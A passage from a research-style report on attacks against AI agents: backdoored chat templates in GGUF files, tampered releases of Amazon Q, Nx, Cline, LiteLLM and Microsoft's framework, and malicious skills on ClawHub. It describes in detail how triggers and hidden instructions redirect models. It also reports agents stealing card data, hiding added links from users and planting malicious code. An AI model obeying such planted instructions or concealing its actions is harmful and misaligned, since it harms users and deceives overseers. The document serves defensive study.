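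The study covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The tasks were judging emotions, spotting spam, finding security flaws in code, comparing numbers and solving logic problems. Plain instructions, such as telling the model that the code it would check had no flaws, worked on every model and task. False examples worked on the emotion, spam and number-comparison tasks, and worked better in long conversations, where the model's earlier wrong answers reinforced them.

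Flawed reasoning was less reliable. It worked well on GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 but poorly on the small version of DeepSeek-R1. It worked less well on the large version than on the first two models, because the large version sometimes noticed the contradiction and hesitated. Asking the model to think step by step did not protect users. In the number task, they had to spell out the correct steps themselves. The study rates each attack as highly, partly or not effective but gives no percentages, so it shows which attacks are possible but not how often they succeed.

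### Chat templates

People who download an open-weight model also download a chat template, often without realising it. The template is a small program that helps to build the model's prompt before every call. It turns the separate messages into the single sequence of tokens that the model reads, and marks which text comes from the operator, the user and the model. In GGUF, a popular format for models that people run on their own machines, the template is stored in the same file as the weights.

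The company that trained the model releases the full weights, and usually someone else converts them to a GGUF file and uploads it. The conversion compresses the weights so the model can run on ordinary computers. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. Anyone who uploads one can replace the template without changing the weights.

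Let *T(m)* be the text that an honest template produces from a conversation *m*. The altered template *T′* contains a trigger phrase *t* and a hidden instruction *s*:

*T′(m) = s followed by T(m), if t appears in the latest message*

*T′(m) = T(m), otherwise*

The instruction goes into the system part of the input, ahead of the operator's prompt. Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as it would from the unaltered template.

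The template belongs to *build* in the agent loop formula, so it is part of the harness code even though it arrives with the weights. An altered template still gives an attacker less control than altering the rest of the harness code, provided that the program running the model only lets templates produce text. A flaw found in 2024 in llama-cpp-python, a program that runs models, let a template run any code on the user's machine. The developers fixed it by restricting what templates can do. An attacker who controls a restricted template can still rewrite everything the model reads, but the harm depends on whether the model follows the attacker's instructions.

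**Effects on answers.** Fogel and colleagues altered the templates of 18 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. A hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers cut the models' average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%. Without the trigger, accuracy changed by less than 2 percentage points on average. The errors were believable. For example, one model said that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest. Another instruction was to include a link chosen by the attacker, which the models did in about 90% of trials when the link was visible and 81% when it was in a hidden comment.

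**Effects on agents.** The researchers also ran two unmodified open-source agents on models with altered templates. Browser Use, a web-browsing agent, shopped for two items in a mock shop. In all four trials that reached the payment form, it sent the customer's name, address and full card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. In three other trials, it did not reach the form and sent nothing. When the developer used an ordinary phrase about getting the program ready for release, OpenHands, a coding agent, added a link to an outside script to the web application it was building. Its explanation of the work did not mention the link. These demonstrations are small, but they follow the attack from an altered file to stolen data.

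For larger tests, Fogel and colleagues used two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which includes banking, office and travel tasks, the attack success rate with the trigger was 61% for Mistral-8B, 69% for GPT-OSS-20B and 19% for Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, it never exceeded 0.8%. In most of the failed attacks on Qwen3-8B, the model either reasoned only about the user's task or reached its token limit before it finished reasoning, so its low rate does not seem to reflect greater caution.

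Defences against prompt injection did little to stop the attack because they look for hostile text in material that arrives after the system prompt. On Agent Security Bench, the other benchmark, the attack succeeded in 83% of trials when the agent used Mistral-8B and had no defence. Two defences lowered the rate only to 79% and 82%. A third cut it to 36%, but the agent then failed all its ordinary tasks.

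**Open and commercial models compared.** In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used hidden instructions to make models give a fixed label to any text that contained a trigger word. They couldn't change the templates of commercial models, so they put the same instruction in the system prompt, which made this part of the experiment a direct test of an altered system prompt. The table gives attack success rates for some of the nine models. The chance rate is what a model without the hidden instruction would score on average, since the attacker's label is correct for some texts.

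| Model | Film reviews | Spam | News topics | Encyclopedia topics | Product types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance rate | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 7.1% | 16.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 47.0% | 64.8% | 79.4% | 54.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9% | 98.8% | 76.5% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6% | 100% | 100% | 93.9% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

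The commercial models almost always followed the instruction, while the smaller open models often failed to. Both research teams conclude that models which follow instructions better are easier to control in this way, though Fogel and colleagues add that they have shown only a correlation. The instruction to mislabel a text looks harmless, so these results don't show how the models would respond to an openly criminal one.

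**Evidence from public files.** Attackers do not yet seem to use altered templates much. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes a scan of about 156,000 GGUF files by the software company Splunk in early 2026. The scan found no malicious templates, and Hodgkinson calls the risk "plausible but currently unexploited". After removing duplicates and noise, he had about 50 unique templates worth inspecting. Fogel and colleagues surveyed far more files and counted 3,130 distinct templates a few months later. The scan is therefore good evidence that altered templates were not common, but it could have missed a few.

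Hugging Face's automatic scans would probably not have caught the altered files. Fogel and colleagues uploaded some altered files of their own, which passed every check, and then removed them. The security company Pillar, which sells a product that detects such files, had already warned in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) that the model's page displays the template from only one of the available files. Hugging Face replied that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for choosing trusted models.

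To check for tampering, a user has to compare the template in the downloaded file itself with the original developer's version. A difference does not prove tampering, though, since many organisations adapt templates for good reasons.

### How often models refuse harmful instructions

Public tests give only indirect evidence of how often models refuse harmful instructions from an operator. Most put the harmful request in the user's message or in material the agent reads, and some do not specify where in the input it appeared.

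*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, compares four models on 194 openly malicious requests in the same agent harness. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) counts how often agents refused when researchers instructed them to break into other computers.

| Test | Model | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | GLM-5.2 | 71.6% |
| Malicious requests | Kimi K3 | 69.6% |
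| Malicious requests | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.8% |
| Malicious requests | K2-Horizon | 58.2% |
| Hacking tasks | GPT-5.4 | 56% |
| Hacking tasks | GPT-5.1 | 33% |
| Hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% |
| Hacking tasks | GPT-5 | 6% |

Refusal rates also vary with the situation. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62%, 0% and 78% of the time in three stages of the hacking experiment. An attacker whose first wording fails can therefore try another, and if they test on a private copy of the agent, nobody else will see the refusals.

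Some models refuse much more often when the request is plainly harmful. In preliminary tests for *PRISM* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-9B complied with none of 1,500 harmful prompts and 9 of 300 prompts from a deception benchmark. Those prompts asked for a written response, while the agents in the table had to carry out a task, which may explain part of the difference.

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of an altered system prompt. The researchers gave OpenClaw, an open-source agent, access to a real email account, a payment service and files. They then tampered with the stored material it keeps between sessions, including the part that defines its identity. With GPT-5.4 as the model, the rate of harmful actions rose from 25.0% without tampering to between 57.7% and 80.8%, depending on which part they altered. They counted only actions the agent took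 without asking for confirmation.

Some evidence also suggests that developers have aimed their safeguards mainly at users. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and files. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) reports that attacks through planted files succeeded 95.4% of the time and indirect prompt injection 92.2%, far more often than attacks typed directly by the user. The study suggests that the defences are weaker against instructions that do not come from the user. These would include an operator's prompt, though the study did not test hostile operators.

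A model may refuse an altered system prompt, and the prompt can't always override what the model learned in training. Honest operators have the same trouble. On 12 July, after the antisemitic posts, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok's answers through the system prompt, and he blamed the underlying model when that didn't work.

### Instructions that look ordinary

The refusal rates above matter less if the attacker asks for something that a business might legitimately want. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested instructions injected into the material that agents read. Swapping the recipient of a confidential email succeeded in up to 88.2% of trials with GPT-5.2. Openly harmful messages and discriminatory profiling succeeded less often because they triggered more refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted much better, with an overall attack success rate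 of about 10% to 13%. But the same requests in a system prompt would carry the operator's authority, which the injected instructions lacked.

The model's input does not show who wrote the system prompt, so the model often cannot tell an attacker's version of an ordinary instruction from an honest one. If an attacker adds the same sentence an honest operator might have written, the model will treat it the same way.

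Suppose 10,000 firms have a system prompt that tells the agent to copy all mail to an archive address, and an attacker wrote that instruction at one of them. A model that always refused would prevent one theft but also stop 9,999 firms from archiving their mail. Developers try to avoid refusals of legitimate instructions. In the *K2-Horizon* comparison, each of the four models refused at most 1.8% of 57 harmless tasks.

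A model could ask the owner to confirm an unfamiliar address, but an agent that questions routine instructions soon becomes a nuisance, and the attacker can describe the address as an archive or an accountant's mailbox. For the small firm's payment assistant, a list of permitted recipients in the harness would stop the copied mail even if the model obeyed the altered prompt. The list would not stop the assistant from following an instruction to favour one supplier, because the firm may have a real contract with that supplier and every payment would go to an approved account. The owner would discover the change only by comparing prices or reading the system prompt.

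## July 2025 to November 2026: Tampered releases of agent software

Altered program code, unlike an altered prompt, works without the model having to follow instructions. Between July 2025 and November 2026, attackers got unauthorised code into official releases of coding agents and of packages that developers use to build agents. In most cases they had first stolen an access token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs and is unrelated to the tokens a model reads. Whoever holds a project's publishing token can upload a new version under the project's name, and many users' machines will then install it automatically.

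Several of these tokens came from the projects' build systems. Open-source projects usually keep their code in a repository on GitHub, where anyone can report a problem in an "issue" or propose a change in a "pull request". Automated jobs test the code, package it and send new versions to the registries. Some of these jobs hold the project's tokens, and some handle text or code from strangers. The attackers looked for a job that did both, or for a way to get from a job that handled strangers' input to one that held tokens.

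### Amazon Q Developer, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The attacker tampered with the assistant's extension for Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. According to CyberInsider, the extension had more than 950,000 installations.

The attacker got in through CodeBuild, an AWS service that builds software automatically. In a bulletin on the flaw, AWS (2025) explains that an outsider could submit a pull request containing code that, when CodeBuild built it, copied the repository's access token from the machine's memory. The attacker gained access to two AWS repositories this way, including the one that contained Amazon Q. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) calls the token "inappropriately scoped", since its holder could change the code as well as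 read it.

Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* pieces together the next steps from public GitHub records. Times are in UTC.

1. On the morning of 13 July 2025, a Sunday, someone opened an issue complaining about Amazon Q. That evening, a different account added a backup file to the repository. Zenity Labs found nothing wrong with the file at that point.
2. At 20:10 the person who had opened the issue changed the backup file. The new version was meant to start Amazon Q's command-line program, switch off its requests for approval and give it a destructive instruction. This file stayed outside the main code, under a separate label.
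3. Twenty minutes later the same person changed the script that packages each release. The script now fetched the altered file and put it in place of a genuine one, but only when it built a version for the public. Tests therefore ran on clean code.
4. On 17 July at 20:29, AWS released version 1.84.0 with the altered file inside.

The SolarWinds intruders also swapped a file during the build, but on the company's private build system. In the AWS case, the change to the packaging script was in a public repository for four days before the release, and AWS still shipped it.

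404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported that the instruction told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The attacker could have written ordinary code to do the same thing. Using the agent made the attack less certain to work, because it required a working copy of the command-line program and a model that would follow the instruction. AWS found that a syntax error had kept the malicious code from running, so the attack never reached the model.

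A fix late on 18 July removed the change to the packaging script. Three people reviewed it, which Zenity Labs found unusual for this project. Version 1.85.0 came out at 03:58 on 19 July, about 31.5 hours after the tampered release. CyberInsider's figure of at least 48 hours doesn't fit these times. AWS first acknowledged the problem publicly on 23 July, after 404 Media broke the story. AWS withdrew version 1.84.0 and told users to remove it, since existing copies still contained the malicious code.

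Critics questioned whether AWS could be so sure that nobody had been harmed. The Stack reported that people could see the faulty instruction executing on customers' machines, although it failed. Corey Quinn, a commentator on AWS, pointed out that the instruction told the agent to record its deletions in a local file that AWS can't read. But AWS based its conclusion on the code itself, so Quinn's objection matters only if the code worked on some machines despite the error. Neither he nor The Stack names a user who lost files.

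The error may have been deliberate. The attacker told 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and could have done much more damage. The attacker's word is weak evidence of good intentions, but the rest of their work was careful. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, noted in The Stack that the attacker had kept the instruction out of the main code, imitated the description of a harmless change and used Amazon's automation to avoid suspicion.

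Bargury also asked when the attacker had stolen the token and what else it could reach. According to his research, the CodeBuild weakness had affected more than the two repositories AWS named. AWS had since deleted some of the public records, which made this harder for outsiders to check. In January 2026, AWS disclosed a related weakness in four other repositories in *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026). Filters meant to admit only trusted people to the build system could also admit an outsider with a suitable account number. That outsider could then have gained administrative rights.

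### Nx, August 2025

On 26 August 2025, attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a software build tool installed about 6 million times a week. Nx is not an agent, but the tampered versions used the agents already on victims' machines.

*S1ngularity*, by Strumpflohner, describes how the attackers got the publishing token. One of the project's automated jobs checked pull request titles in a way that could cause part of a title to be run as a command. The attackers submitted a pull request with commands in its title. Those commands ran with the repository's permissions and captured a GitHub token that could change code. The attackers used this token to start the publishing job on a branch they had altered, and through that job they obtained the token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

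The malicious versions were available for four hours. Nx's developers knew from the missing signed provenance that these versions had not come from the normal build. That knowledge did not protect users at the time, because npm also installs packages without provenance.

When a user installed one of these versions, a script collected passwords and tokens and posted them in a public repository under the victim's own GitHub account. It also looked for the command-line versions of the agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it switched off the agent's requests for approval and told it to list files likely to contain secrets. The script gave this instruction as the agent's owner would, without altering the agent's code, system prompt or model.

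Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* measures how well this worked, using data from more than a thousand victims. The attempts failed in several ways:

- About half the victims had none of the three agents. Others had one that was out of credit, badly configured or not logged in.
- Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini refused less often, but its default settings, which confine it to the project's folder, blocked almost another quarter of its searches.
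- In many other cases the agent searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

The agents delivered data in fewer than a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 files that leaked through them contained fewer than 100 different working secrets. The attackers rewrote the instruction twice during the attack. The models began to refuse when one rewrite described the search as authorised penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission.

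The ordinary part of the malware did far more harm. It exposed secrets from more than 1,700 users, and Wiz counts over 2,000 different secrets that it or others verified. In a second phase, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make public more than 6,700 private repositories belonging to at least 480 accounts, two thirds of them organisations. A third phase exposed over 500 repositories of a single organisation.

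Removing the packages could not stop these later phases, because the stolen tokens still worked. More than a day after GitHub took down the first batch of leaked data, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid. That share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. Over 40% of the leaked npm tokens (almost 100) were still valid when Wiz published its analysis, and an attacker could have used any one of them to start a similar attack.

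It is unclear why the attackers used agents. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* notes that a simple search command could have found the same files, and suggests that the attackers were trying out an idea. Wiz mentions that malware containing a request in plain English may escape scanners that look for known malicious code. In this case, however, using agents made the attack much less reliable.

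### Cline, February 2026

The attack on Cline began with an agent meant to help the project's own developers. Cline is an open-source coding agent. Most people use it as a code editor extension, and the company had celebrated 5 million installations, but it also comes as a command-line program on npm.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a bot to read new issues, sort them and write first replies. The bot used Claude and could run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could set it off by opening an issue. The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed what this made possible, and Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, sets out the chain from an issue to the publishing tokens:

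1. The bot's harness copied the title of each issue straight into the model's prompt. A title could therefore contain a prompt injection. Khan tried this on his own copy of the repository, with a title that posed as an error message and asked the bot to install a helper package. Claude complied in every attempt.
2. A package can include a script that runs during installation. The attacker's code would therefore run before the model had any chance to look at it.
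3. The bot's job had few permissions and no publishing tokens. But it shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. The cache is a store of files that GitHub keeps so that jobs don't have to download them again. The attacker's code could fill it until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then leave altered ones in their place.
4. That night, the publishing job would load the altered files and run the attacker's code, which could then copy the tokens for npm and for two registries of editor extensions.
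5. These tokens belonged to the nightly versions, but the registries tied them to a publisher or a package and did not distinguish test versions from regular ones. The holder could publish an official release.

The attacker used prompt injection only to run the first command on the build system. The techniques used after that were older than agents. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, concedes that letting a model run commands while it reads text from strangers amounts to letting every GitHub user run commands.

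Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times by email and direct message, but received only a ticket number in reply. On 9 February he published his findings, and Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes. Its staff also began replacing the publishing tokens, but for npm they deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The management page they checked showed no active tokens because it did not display the exposed token.

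Cline was also warned. On 10 February Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working credentials for Cline, and he passed it on to the company. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token. But at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program.

The tampered release of Cline differed from the previous version in a single file, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026). In that file, the attacker had changed the version number and added one installation step, which put OpenClaw, the open-source agent, on the user's machine. Cline's own program was bit-for-bit identical to the last genuine version. The company published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., about eight hours after the tampered one. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays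 an estimate of about 4,000 downloads in that time. The editor extensions were not affected, and Rizwan reports that the attacker took no user data.

Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. The blog post that LWN quotes stresses that OpenClaw is an agent with full access to the system and that nobody had agreed to install it. Plate's assessment is fair for the harm that occurred, but the access was far more dangerous, because the attacker could have used the same token to deliver an altered agent to the same 4,000 machines. Before 9 February, anyone who had also copied the extension tokens could have reached Cline's main user base.

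Bargury (2026), who had also reconstructed the Amazon Q attack, found in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* that somebody had used the injection against the real bot on 28 January, 12 days before Khan published his report. The attacker's text closely followed Khan's own tests. Khan had kept his report private until then, but he had run the tests in a public copy of the repository, which exposed the method.

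The account behind the January injection had a name that imitated one of GitHub's own. A day earlier, its user had probed a repository that another company, New Relic, had set up for people who look for security flaws in return for a reward. Bargury concludes from this and from the harmless contents of the February release that the attacker was probably such a bug hunter who wanted to demonstrate the flaw. Khan separately noticed suspicious failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, which suggest that somebody had tampered with the cache. These findings are consistent, but the link between the January account and the February upload remains an inference, and Rizwan refers only to "a third party".

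### LiteLLM, March 2026

The attackers reached LiteLLM's build system through a security tool, so they did not need to attack LiteLLM's own repository. LiteLLM is an open-source package that gives programs a common way to call many different models. Developers download it about 3 million times a day, and agents often install it as a component.

The tool was Trivy, a scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known weaknesses. Integrity360 traces the attack to late February 2026, when an autonomous AI bot called "hackerbot-claw" exploited a badly configured job in Trivy's repository and stole a GitHub token. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP used what remained of this access to distribute a version of Trivy that stole credentials. LiteLLM's build system was not set to use a particular version of Trivy, so it ran the corrupted one, which stole the project's token for publishing to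 PyPI, the main registry for Python packages.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) both trace the theft to Trivy, though LiteLLM says only that it believes this. Trend Micro, citing an analysis by the company FutureSearch, says instead that the attacker hijacked the maintainers' accounts. The Trivy explanation is more persuasive because the project and the registry can see their own records. The claim about the AI bot's role comes from Integrity360.

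On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, two tampered versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI. They searched the machine for credentials and other sensitive files and sent what they found to the attackers. Integrity360 also describes a backdoor that stayed on the machine and regularly checked for further programs to run. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes, blocking further downloads.

By then users had downloaded a compromised version more than 40,000 times, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026). That number is plausible, because 3 million downloads a day would normally mean about 83,000 in 40 minutes, and many programs ask for a fixed older version. It isn't a count of victims, because automated systems may download the same package many times. People who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made image were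 not affected, because it used fixed versions of its components.

Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the attack because a bug in the attackers' code made it keep starting new copies of itself until the machine crashed. Trend Micro believes that without this bug the theft would have continued unnoticed. The XZ backdoor was also discovered through a side effect.

Three days later the same campaign compromised Telnyx, a package for telephone services. Datadog Security Labs advises anyone who installed the affected versions of either package to assume that the attackers have every credential on the machine. An attacker with the same access to LiteLLM could also have altered the requests and answers that pass through it, as a malicious router can, but PyPI describes the added code only as credential-harvesting malware.

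### Two worms and a test, May to July 2026

A worm is malware that spreads by itself from one victim to the next. A worm that spreads through a package registry can steal a developer's publishing tokens and use them to upload infected versions of that developer's packages, which then infect other developers. Integrity360 reports that TeamPCP released a worm in the days between the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM.

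Two later worms, Mini Shai-Hulud in May 2026 and Miasma in June, used the configuration files of coding assistants to persist on a machine. With some assistants, a project's configuration file can list programs to start at the beginning of each session. A worm that adds itself to this list starts again whenever the developer opens the project with the assistant, even after the infected package has been removed. Anyone else who receives a copy of the project folder may start the worm too.

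The harness starts the program based on its settings, without involving the model, so safety training can't prevent it. Deleting the infected package isn't enough to clean the machine, and a developer may not think to check the assistant's settings. OpenAI confirmed that two of its employees' devices were affected.

In July 2026, during a test, an agent run by the UK AI Security Institute tried to place malicious code in an open-source project. This attempt and the theft that Integrity360 attributes to "hackerbot-claw" suggest that projects will have to expect such attempts from agents as well as people.

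### Microsoft's agent-framework, November 2026

Agent Framework is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building agents. On 17 November 2026, somebody published two malicious versions of its official Python package, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* reports that the security companies StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket detected them. OX puts the package's normal downloads at 192,534 a month.

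Both versions installed a small file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the malicious code ran even if the developer never used the framework. Developers who did use it would have noticed nothing, because the tampered versions relied on Microsoft's genuine core package and worked as usual. In the second version, the attacker restored one of Microsoft's original files and moved the start-up instruction to a separate file, which made the change harder to spot.

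The code collected passwords and keys from the running programs and from the settings of cloud services, registries and other developer tools. It also tried to get new tokens from the cloud services. Build systems often have standing permission to request these tokens, so the attacker may still have access after a company replaces all its stored passwords. StepSecurity cautions that the code only attempted the requests, and nobody has confirmed that any service granted them.

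PyPI quarantined version 1.26.1, but the attacker could still publish and uploaded 1.26.2, which PyPI also quarantined. As of 19 November, 1.26.0 was the last clean version, and none of the three companies had explained how the attacker gained publishing access.

### Why theft dominates

The table lists the cases in which attackers altered or misused an agent first and the cases of plain theft last. The Cline case belongs to neither group and is listed between them.

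| Case | Kind | What the attackers did with their access | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Agent altered | Shipped an instruction to delete files and cloud resources | None, according to AWS |
| Nx | Agent misused, host robbed | Had victims' agents search for files; also stole credentials directly | Secrets of over 1,700 users leaked; over 6,700 private repositories exposed |
| Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma | Agent's settings altered | Used the settings to keep the worms running | Two OpenAI employee devices affected |
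| Cline | Neither | Installed a second agent | About 4,000 downloads; no data taken, according to Cline |
| LiteLLM | Host robbed | Collected credentials and files | Over 40,000 downloads |
| Microsoft's agent-framework | Host robbed | Collected credentials and requested new ones | Number of victims not known |

Even in the first group, agents did little of the damage. The instruction to Amazon Q failed, and the worms needed only a setting that starts programs. Nx is the only case in which agents demonstrably worked for the attackers at scale, and even there ordinary code stole far more than the agents found. In *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, Wiz likewise judges that attackers in several such incidents used AI only for things they could have done without it.

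An attacker who steals credentials often doesn't need to control the agent, because the credentials can be used from another machine. In the example of the small firm's payment assistant, an attacker with the mailbox password can read the mail without going through the assistant, so the assistant's log has no record of it.

Timing also gives attackers a reason to steal credentials rather than alter an agent's behaviour. The tampered releases with known removal times were available for between 40 minutes and 31.5 hours. An attacker who wants an altered agent to divert a payment has to wait until the user has a payment to make, and loses control when the user installs the next version. A credential thief needs the code to run only once, and the stolen credentials can stay useful for a long time, as the Nx tokens did.

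The same credential-stealing code also works in almost any package. TeamPCP used such malware in a security scanner, a model library and a telephone package without needing to understand what each one did. Changing an agent's behaviour, by contrast, requires knowledge of that agent, and if the attacker works through the model, the model may refuse. Developers' machines and build systems are also unusually valuable targets because they hold the tokens for publishing more packages. Credentials stolen from Trivy's users made the attack on LiteLLM possible.

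This balance could shift if stolen credentials become less useful. If a token expires within an hour or works only on one machine, the attacker has more reason to stay on that machine and act through the agent. The request for fresh tokens in the agent-framework attack may already be a response to short-lived credentials.

Theft may also be less dominant than the record suggests, since the record contains only the attacks that somebody noticed. Security scanners look for code that gathers passwords and sends them to an unknown address, and people discovered several of these attacks through a crash, a missing signature or an unexpected program. A release that made an agent quietly favour one supplier would show none of these signs.

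## 2026: Poisoned instruction files, skills and tool descriptions

Publishing instructions for other people's agents is much easier than tampering with an official release, which usually requires stealing a publishing token. In early 2026, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could upload a skill to ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious ones. Strangers can also influence an agent through instruction files in software projects and the descriptions of outside tools.

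### How other people's text becomes instructions

Many coding agents read a project's AGENTS.md file to learn how the project is organised and which conventions to follow. According to *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026), a post on a personal blog, OpenAI's Codex loads these files before it begins work, keeps them for the whole session and treats them as trusted. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes this trust as intended. But the file may come from a stranger who published the project, or from a program that runs while the agent builds the project.

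*Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent searches for skills that match the user's request and loads their text into the model's input without checking the content. The model then treats all of the text, including sample code, as guidance. According to *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the text may go into the system prompt. When Qu and colleagues reported a weakness in how Claude Code loads skills, Anthropic acknowledged that the agent treats a skill's content as instructions without asking the user for separate permission.

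The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. An MCP server sends the harness the name and a plain-language description of each tool it offers. The harness puts these into the model's input so that the model can choose a tool. The model therefore reads the descriptions before it calls any tool, and it has to rely on them to use the tools. Whoever runs the server can change the descriptions later.

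Poisoned instruction files, skills and tool descriptions give an attacker roughly as much control as an altered system prompt, and how much depends on how reliably the model follows the instructions. Skills can give an attacker more control because many include scripts. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that 44.3% of the 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 contained executable code. The security company Snyk (2026) points out that an OpenClaw skill inherits the agent's access to the command line, files, stored credentials, messaging accounts and long-term memory.

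### Malicious skills on ClawHub

The security company Koi (2026) published one of the first large counts of malicious skills. Its researcher Oren Yomtov had an OpenClaw bot examine all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and checked every finding himself. They found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. These skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, video downloaders and similar utilities, and their documentation listed a component that users supposedly had to install first. On Macs the component was Atomic Stealer, malware that collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Atomic Stealer costs $500 to $1,000 a month, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026).

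Other auditors arrived at very different figures. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh, another registry, and its reviewers confirmed 76 as malicious. The security company Bitdefender estimated the share at about 17%, according to Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks. *SKILLLITE* (2026) describes a study of 98,380 skills from public registries in which researchers confirmed 157 as malicious based on their behaviour.

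| Audit | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Bot's findings, each checked by a person |
| Koi, update of 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | Under 8% | Continued scanning |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Automated scan, then human review |
| Study described in *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% | Observed behaviour |

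Timing explains part of the difference. ClawHub nearly quadrupled in size between Koi's two counts, so the share of skills that were malicious fell even though their number more than doubled.

The auditors also applied different standards. Snyk found security flaws of any kind in 1,467 skills, which its report's title calls malicious payloads, although the count includes honest mistakes such as a key left in the text. It found critical problems in 534. Its automated check for malicious code flagged 5.3% of the ClawHub skills, or roughly 200. The 76 confirmed cases are a minimum because reviewers looked at hundreds of skills but not all of them. *After the Party* (2026), a study of OpenClaw's skill registry, cautions that a match with a suspicious text pattern is much weaker evidence than a label based on a confirmed incident.

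A few prolific uploaders had an even larger effect. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that one account had published more than 300 infected skills. Without the ClawHavoc campaign, Koi's first audit would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or about 0.2%, close to the share in the study of 98,380 skills. Snyk likewise counts a malicious skill again whenever someone republishes it under a new name. These percentages are therefore a poor measure of a user's risk, which depends on how many people installed each skill.

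Later reports have made the figures more confusing. *ASTELD* (2026) credits the count of 824 to Bitdefender, although Koi published it as its own, and gives a later total of 1,184. *SKILLLITE* cites a Cisco figure of over 800 malicious skills, or roughly 20% of ClawHub. This implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, far fewer than Koi had scanned when it reported 824.

OpenClaw responded by adding a way to report skills and having the malware-scanning service VirusTotal check every upload. According to The Decoder, the scanner blocks skills it flags as malicious and rescans all active ones daily, but it can't reliably catch hostile instructions written in plain language. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills in June 2026, including two that stole data from Macs. That month, the security firm AIR got a harmless fake skill past scanners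 from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents, but it is the only source for that figure (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

### The skills.sh campaign

The attacker behind a campaign in July 2026 let skills gain popularity before making them malicious. The skills were copies of those for Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and the attacker distributed them through skills.sh, which belongs to the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs what happened:

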